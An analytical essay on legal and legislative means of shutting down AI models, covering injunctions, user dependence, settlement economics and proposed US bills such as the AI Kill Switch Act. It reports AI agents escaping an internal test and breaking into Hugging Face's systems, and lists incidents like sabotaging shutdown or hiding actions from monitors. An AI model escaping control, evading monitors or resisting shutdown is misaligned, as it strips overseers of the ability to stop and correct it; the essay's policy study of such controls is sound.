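Courts are easier to hold to account. A judge hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Anthropic received a confidential letter with no explanation, and the export-control statute exempts the department from most ordinary judicial review. Companies can still bring some challenges in court. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, pointed out in the supply-chain dispute that a statute limiting review does not protect officials who act outside the statute or violate the Constitution. But one person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." A lawsuit takes months, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to settle.

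An agency that can switch off a model on its own authority can use that power against a company its leaders dislike or spare one they like. Lin found that the Pentagon had used its designation against a company its leaders disliked. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a procedure because of this risk.

American law combines agencies and courts in different ways. Under federal workplace-safety law, as Perez describes it, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the labor secretary has to ask a judge to do so. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days if there is no time to sue. The Clean Air Act's approach suits a dangerous AI model better, because the agency could shut the model down the same evening but would need a judge's agreement to keep it offline beyond 60 days.

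## How dependence weakens the threat, and how orders can be designed to withstand it

Under an arrangement like the Clean Air Act's, users could go without an AI model for up to 60 days before a judge decided whether it should stay offline. How much they had lost by then would depend on what they used it for and how easily they could replace it.

### Depending on AI and depending on one model

More than a billion people use AI. Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, a quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

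These figures exaggerate dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a year counts as a user but would hardly miss it. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not risen. The figures also cover AI in general, while a court order would normally remove one model or one company's products. A user who loses one model can turn to another, so the loss is roughly

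(value of the model − value of the best substitute) × time without the model + cost of switching

Suppose a programmer gets $1,000 a month of value from a model and would get $950 a month from a rival, and that switching takes $400 worth of work. Losing the model for a year would cost the programmer 12 × $50 + $400 = $1,000. A lawyer who counted the model's full value would put the loss at $12,000.

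Such numbers are plausible for many users because the gap between the best models is small. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best closed ones.

Switching is harder when everyone has to do it at once. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT failed for several hours, and two rivals, Claude and Perplexity, had trouble the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded them, though nobody confirmed this. Most people can wait out a few hours, but a suspension lasting months would push them to rivals, which might not have enough chips to serve them all. A hospital might also need months to test a new model before trusting it with patients' notes.

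Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. So many users protested that within about a day the company promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove the model again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February despite more protests.

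Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them described losing GPT-4o as a bereavement. But most users had switched during the six months when GPT-4o and its replacement were both available, so a period of overlap probably makes a withdrawal much less disruptive. Several families also blame GPT-4o in lawsuits over suicides, so a judge could treat users' attachment to a chatbot as evidence of harm as well as of dependence.

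### How a product can outgrow a lawsuit

If a chatbot harms its own users, the harm and the cost of stopping it grow together, and popularity makes no difference to Posner's comparison. That changes when the victims are a fixed group of outsiders. If N users would each lose c dollars, and their number grows by a fraction g each year, the cost to users of stopping the product after t years is

c × N × (1 + g)^t

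Suppose a model reveals the medical records of some patients, and leaving it in service would do them another $200 million of harm. The model has 2 million users when the patients sue. Each user would lose $20 if it were shut down, and the number of users doubles every year. To keep the example simple, the patients are sure to win and the company's own losses don't count.

| Years since filing | Users | Cost to users of stopping | Harm to patients from continuing | Better choice |
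|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | $40 million | $200 million | Stop |
| 1 | 4 million | $80 million | $200 million | Stop |
| 2 | 8 million | $160 million | $200 million | Stop |
| 3 | 16 million | $320 million | $200 million | Continue |

An order that was clearly justified on the day the patients sued stops being justified after about 28 months. That falls to about 21 months if each user's loss also grows by 25% a year because people build more of their work around the model. These growth rates are not extreme, since the number of BlackBerry users rose more than thirteenfold during one appeal.

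The company can speed this up. At the end of the second year, users' losses would have to rise by another $40 million to outweigh the case for a shutdown. Giving free accounts to 2.5 million people would add $50 million if they came to depend on the model as much as existing users do. Signing up a thousand hospitals that would each lose $50,000 would add the same amount. If a shutdown would cost the company $500 million, the hospital contracts are worth having even at a loss. Executives could do all this without considering the courts, because growing quickly and signing up hospitals is good business anyway.

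Better substitutes have the opposite effect because they reduce each user's loss. If rivals improved fast enough to halve that loss every year, the total would stay at $40 million however many people signed up. The patients' lawyers should therefore collect evidence on how easily users can switch, and update it during the case.

Judges could also give less weight to dependence that a company builds after it is sued. In the Word case, the Federal Circuit similarly refused to count Microsoft's cost of redesigning the program. But that cost fell on the infringer, while a clinic that signs up for a chatbot during a lawsuit has done nothing wrong. Property law handles a comparable problem with *lis pendens*, a public notice that warns buyers that land is the subject of a lawsuit and binds them to the result. A judge could likewise order an AI company to tell new business customers that a court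 might order the model withdrawn. Customers who signed up anyway would have a weaker complaint and a good reason to arrange a backup, but the notice would also scare customers away from a company that might win.

### What a company will pay to remove the threat

Few lawsuits reach a judgment. If an enforced shutdown would cost a company L dollars, and the company puts the probability of that at p, it should be willing to pay up to about p × L to settle. It might pay more if the loss would bankrupt it.

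As the BlackBerry settlement suggested, dependence lowers p but raises L. Suppose that growth changes the numbers like this:

| | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss from a shutdown (L) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Probability of a shutdown (p) | 40% | 10% |
| Most the company would pay (p × L) | $400 million | $1 billion |

A patent owner who wants money gains from the defendant's growth, even though the order has become much less likely. NTP did well out of BlackBerry in this way. Its lawyer Kevin Anderson recalled in his talk at the University of Virginia School of Law that analysts thought the settlement could reach $1.5 billion, and that one firm gave $3 billion as the worst case. If RIM stood to lose about $3 billion, the $612.5 million it paid would fit a 20% chance of a shutdown. (This is only a rough guide, because RIM also owed damages for its past infringement.)

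The same growth hurts a state that wants a dangerous chatbot shut down. Its chance of getting a shutdown has fallen from 40% to 10%, and the larger sum it could collect would leave the chatbot running. The company would never agree to withdraw the chatbot, because that would cost it the full $10 billion, while its expected loss from the threat is only $1 billion.

The state can still bargain for a repair. If a safer version would cost $600 million, the company would agree to it now, though it would have refused when it was smaller and the threat was worth $400 million. Dependence can therefore help a public enforcer when the problem has a known fix. It hurts most when the danger comes from something the model has learned that nobody knows how to remove, because the only adequate remedy is then a shutdown, which the company will always fight.

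A large L also makes weak claims valuable. Suppose someone who suffered at most $5 million of harm from the use of their data asks a court to order the deletion of a model worth $20 billion, and has a 2% chance of winning. The company should be willing to pay up to $400 million to settle, at least eighty times the harm. Wilf-Townsend calls this "bet-the-company litigation". Paying one claimant would encourage others.

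Making shutdowns more likely in all cases would increase the settlements that plaintiffs can extract with weak claims. Raising the chance of deletion from 2% to 4% would double a weak claim's settlement value. It is safer to make orders more likely only after the plaintiff has proved a serious danger, or only in lawsuits that public agencies bring. Agencies can misuse weak cases too, but they would seek concessions rather than money.

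### Designing orders that can survive

The simplest way for a court to deal with a growing number of users is to act early. In the patients' case, an order on the day of filing would cost users $40 million instead of $320 million. A judge could also let current users keep the system but forbid the company to add new ones until the trial, much as farmers kept the alfalfa they had already planted while new planting stopped. That would cost existing users nothing and keep the cost of a later shutdown at $40 million.

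But a judge knows least at the start of a case, and a mistake then could put the company out of business. A developer that cannot take new customers for two years will probably lose its market even if it wins the trial, and its customers may end up with a less careful competitor. Early relief makes most sense when the evidence is already strong and the case is likely to be slow.

A phased order starts where the danger is greatest and dependence is smallest. It might first require the company to disable the model's ability to control other computers, then close the model to new customers, then to the general public, and finally to hospitals and emergency services. The judge could see how well people were coping with each stage before the next one began. But each stage also gives the company another chance to ask for a delay, and it can lobby for an exemption while the case continues. Exemptions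 may also be hard to police, as the Justice Department found when it tried to identify the government's BlackBerry users.

Going back to an earlier model keeps the service running, as it did for ChatGPT in April 2025. A court could require a developer to keep its last safe version ready to run at short notice. But there may be no safe version, and an older model might have weaker safeguards against jailbreaks. The faster models improve, the less useful this remedy would be, because a product built around the new model's abilities might not work with the old one.

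A developer could also plan in advance for its own shutdown. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest American banks must file plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go bankrupt without destabilizing the financial system. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest banks. An AI company's plan might list the customers who could not safely lose the model, name a tested substitute for each, and estimate how long the change would take. A judge could then use those estimates, rather than a last-minute guess, to shorten or lengthen a deadline. A company that had told regulators its customers could switch in a week would also struggle to convince a judge that they could not switch at all.

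The record of plans for failing banks is not encouraging. Swiss regulators had one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was collapsing in March 2023, the government arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. Officials may also be afraid to carry out a plan for an AI company, particularly if nobody has rehearsed it. Regular drills, in which customers used a substitute system for a day, would make the plan more credible and show which customers had no substitute.

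Judges who distrust both sides' witnesses can appoint their own expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, whom both sides may cross-examine. An independent engineer could tell the judge whether retraining takes five months. But most people who know how the largest models work have worked for the company or a competitor, and many own shares. The judge also can't hand the decision to the expert. In 1997 Judge Jackson gave the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig a central role in an earlier case against Microsoft, and the D.C. Circuit cancelled the appointment the next year because Jackson had handed over too much of the case.

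Congress could also limit courts' discretion to weigh competing harms when deciding whether to issue an order, as it did in the Endangered Species Act, the law at issue in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*. A statute could require suspension of any system with a specified dangerous ability and let judges consider users' losses only when setting the timetable. A company could then no longer avoid an order by gaining more users.

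But a fixed trigger can easily be wrong. A test for dangerous abilities that made sense in 2026 might catch harmless models by 2028, or miss dangerous ones that developers had trained to score just below the threshold. Companies would also challenge the law in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines three grounds on which judges might strike down restrictions on AI models: the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it with these challenges in mind.

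### Proposals for a power to stop AI

Perez wants developers and others to have a legal duty to keep every part of an AI agent system stoppable. He would also let authorities send emergency orders to the infrastructure that agents run on. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why this might be needed. About 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace them to itself. Until then, nobody would have known which developer to name in a court order.

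His other proposals assume that some attempts to stop an AI system will fail. He wants fallbacks that do not rely on AI, so that a hospital or power company could keep going while engineers tried to regain control. These would also make an order easier to grant, because losing the model would harm the public less. But keeping staff and equipment ready for an emergency that may never come is expensive, and companies often adopt AI to save that money.

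The most detailed shutdown bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used computing power costing more than $100 million. These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off a single account, a pattern of use or the whole system. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping its developer's control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

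The bill takes dependence into account by requiring the secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the system down or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The company would have to warn users and preserve the weights, so a shutdown would be reversible and the evidence would survive. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* quotes a supporter who expects developers that can stop their agents to win more customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that businesses that rely on a model could suddenly lose it.

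The bill has some serious gaps. The secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident, not on a credible warning of an attack. Incidents during "structured testing" do not count, and OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack began as such a test, though the government would reply that the agents had left the test by then. The fine for defying an order is at most $20 million a day, which a service earning $50 million a day could pay while staying open, though the government could also go to court. The bill does not specify when a system may restart. A company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order during its appeal. The judges would then probably weigh the public interest in the usual way, so they could still suspend the order because of users' losses.

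Three other bills would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check the models. Under the July version, a new under secretary would license those organisations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

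Blocking a model before its release avoids most of the problem of dependence. It also shifts the burden of delay to the company, which loses money while it waits for approval instead of gaining users while a court considers an injunction. But testers will miss some dangers, so a licensing law would still need a way to stop models already in use. Amazon, for example, reported the weakness in Fable 5 two days after the model came out.

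The SAFE AI Act draft includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that this power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the draft would take effect after 18 months. The draft would also let regulators limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities, which would slow future products without taking anything away from current users. The three bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a state like Florida could still seek its own orders.

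Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would make a shutdown much harder. According to Politico, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds specify how severe the harm must be but not how probable, so a judge might have trouble with a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, much as under *Winter*.

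The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. That omission may matter less than he fears, because a judge would be unlikely to overlook a danger that the government had just proved. But a company's lawyers could always point to the harms that the draft does tell the judge to consider, and those harms would be greatest for a popular model.

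The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today, and attributes the proposal to the government's recent treatment of Anthropic. Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving a judge, since officials took its two best models offline in June with a confidential letter. An arrangement like the Clean Air Act's could address that concern, especially with a deadline of a few days instead of 60. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

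| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What the order would depend on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | Public authorities, including through infrastructure providers | Evidence that regulators and evaluators have a right to see | Academic proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has already occurred | Introduced in the House in July |
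| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger before release, or serious and immediate danger afterwards | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Whether the developer has approval to release the model | Introduced in the Senate in December |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department regulator | Danger, with independent organisations checking the model | Proposed in the House |
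| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Circulated privately, then leaked |

Congress has not passed any of these. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill, but senators expected no movement on it or on two rival AI bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the same month that 11 House AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the floor. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in a Congress that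 Democrats control.
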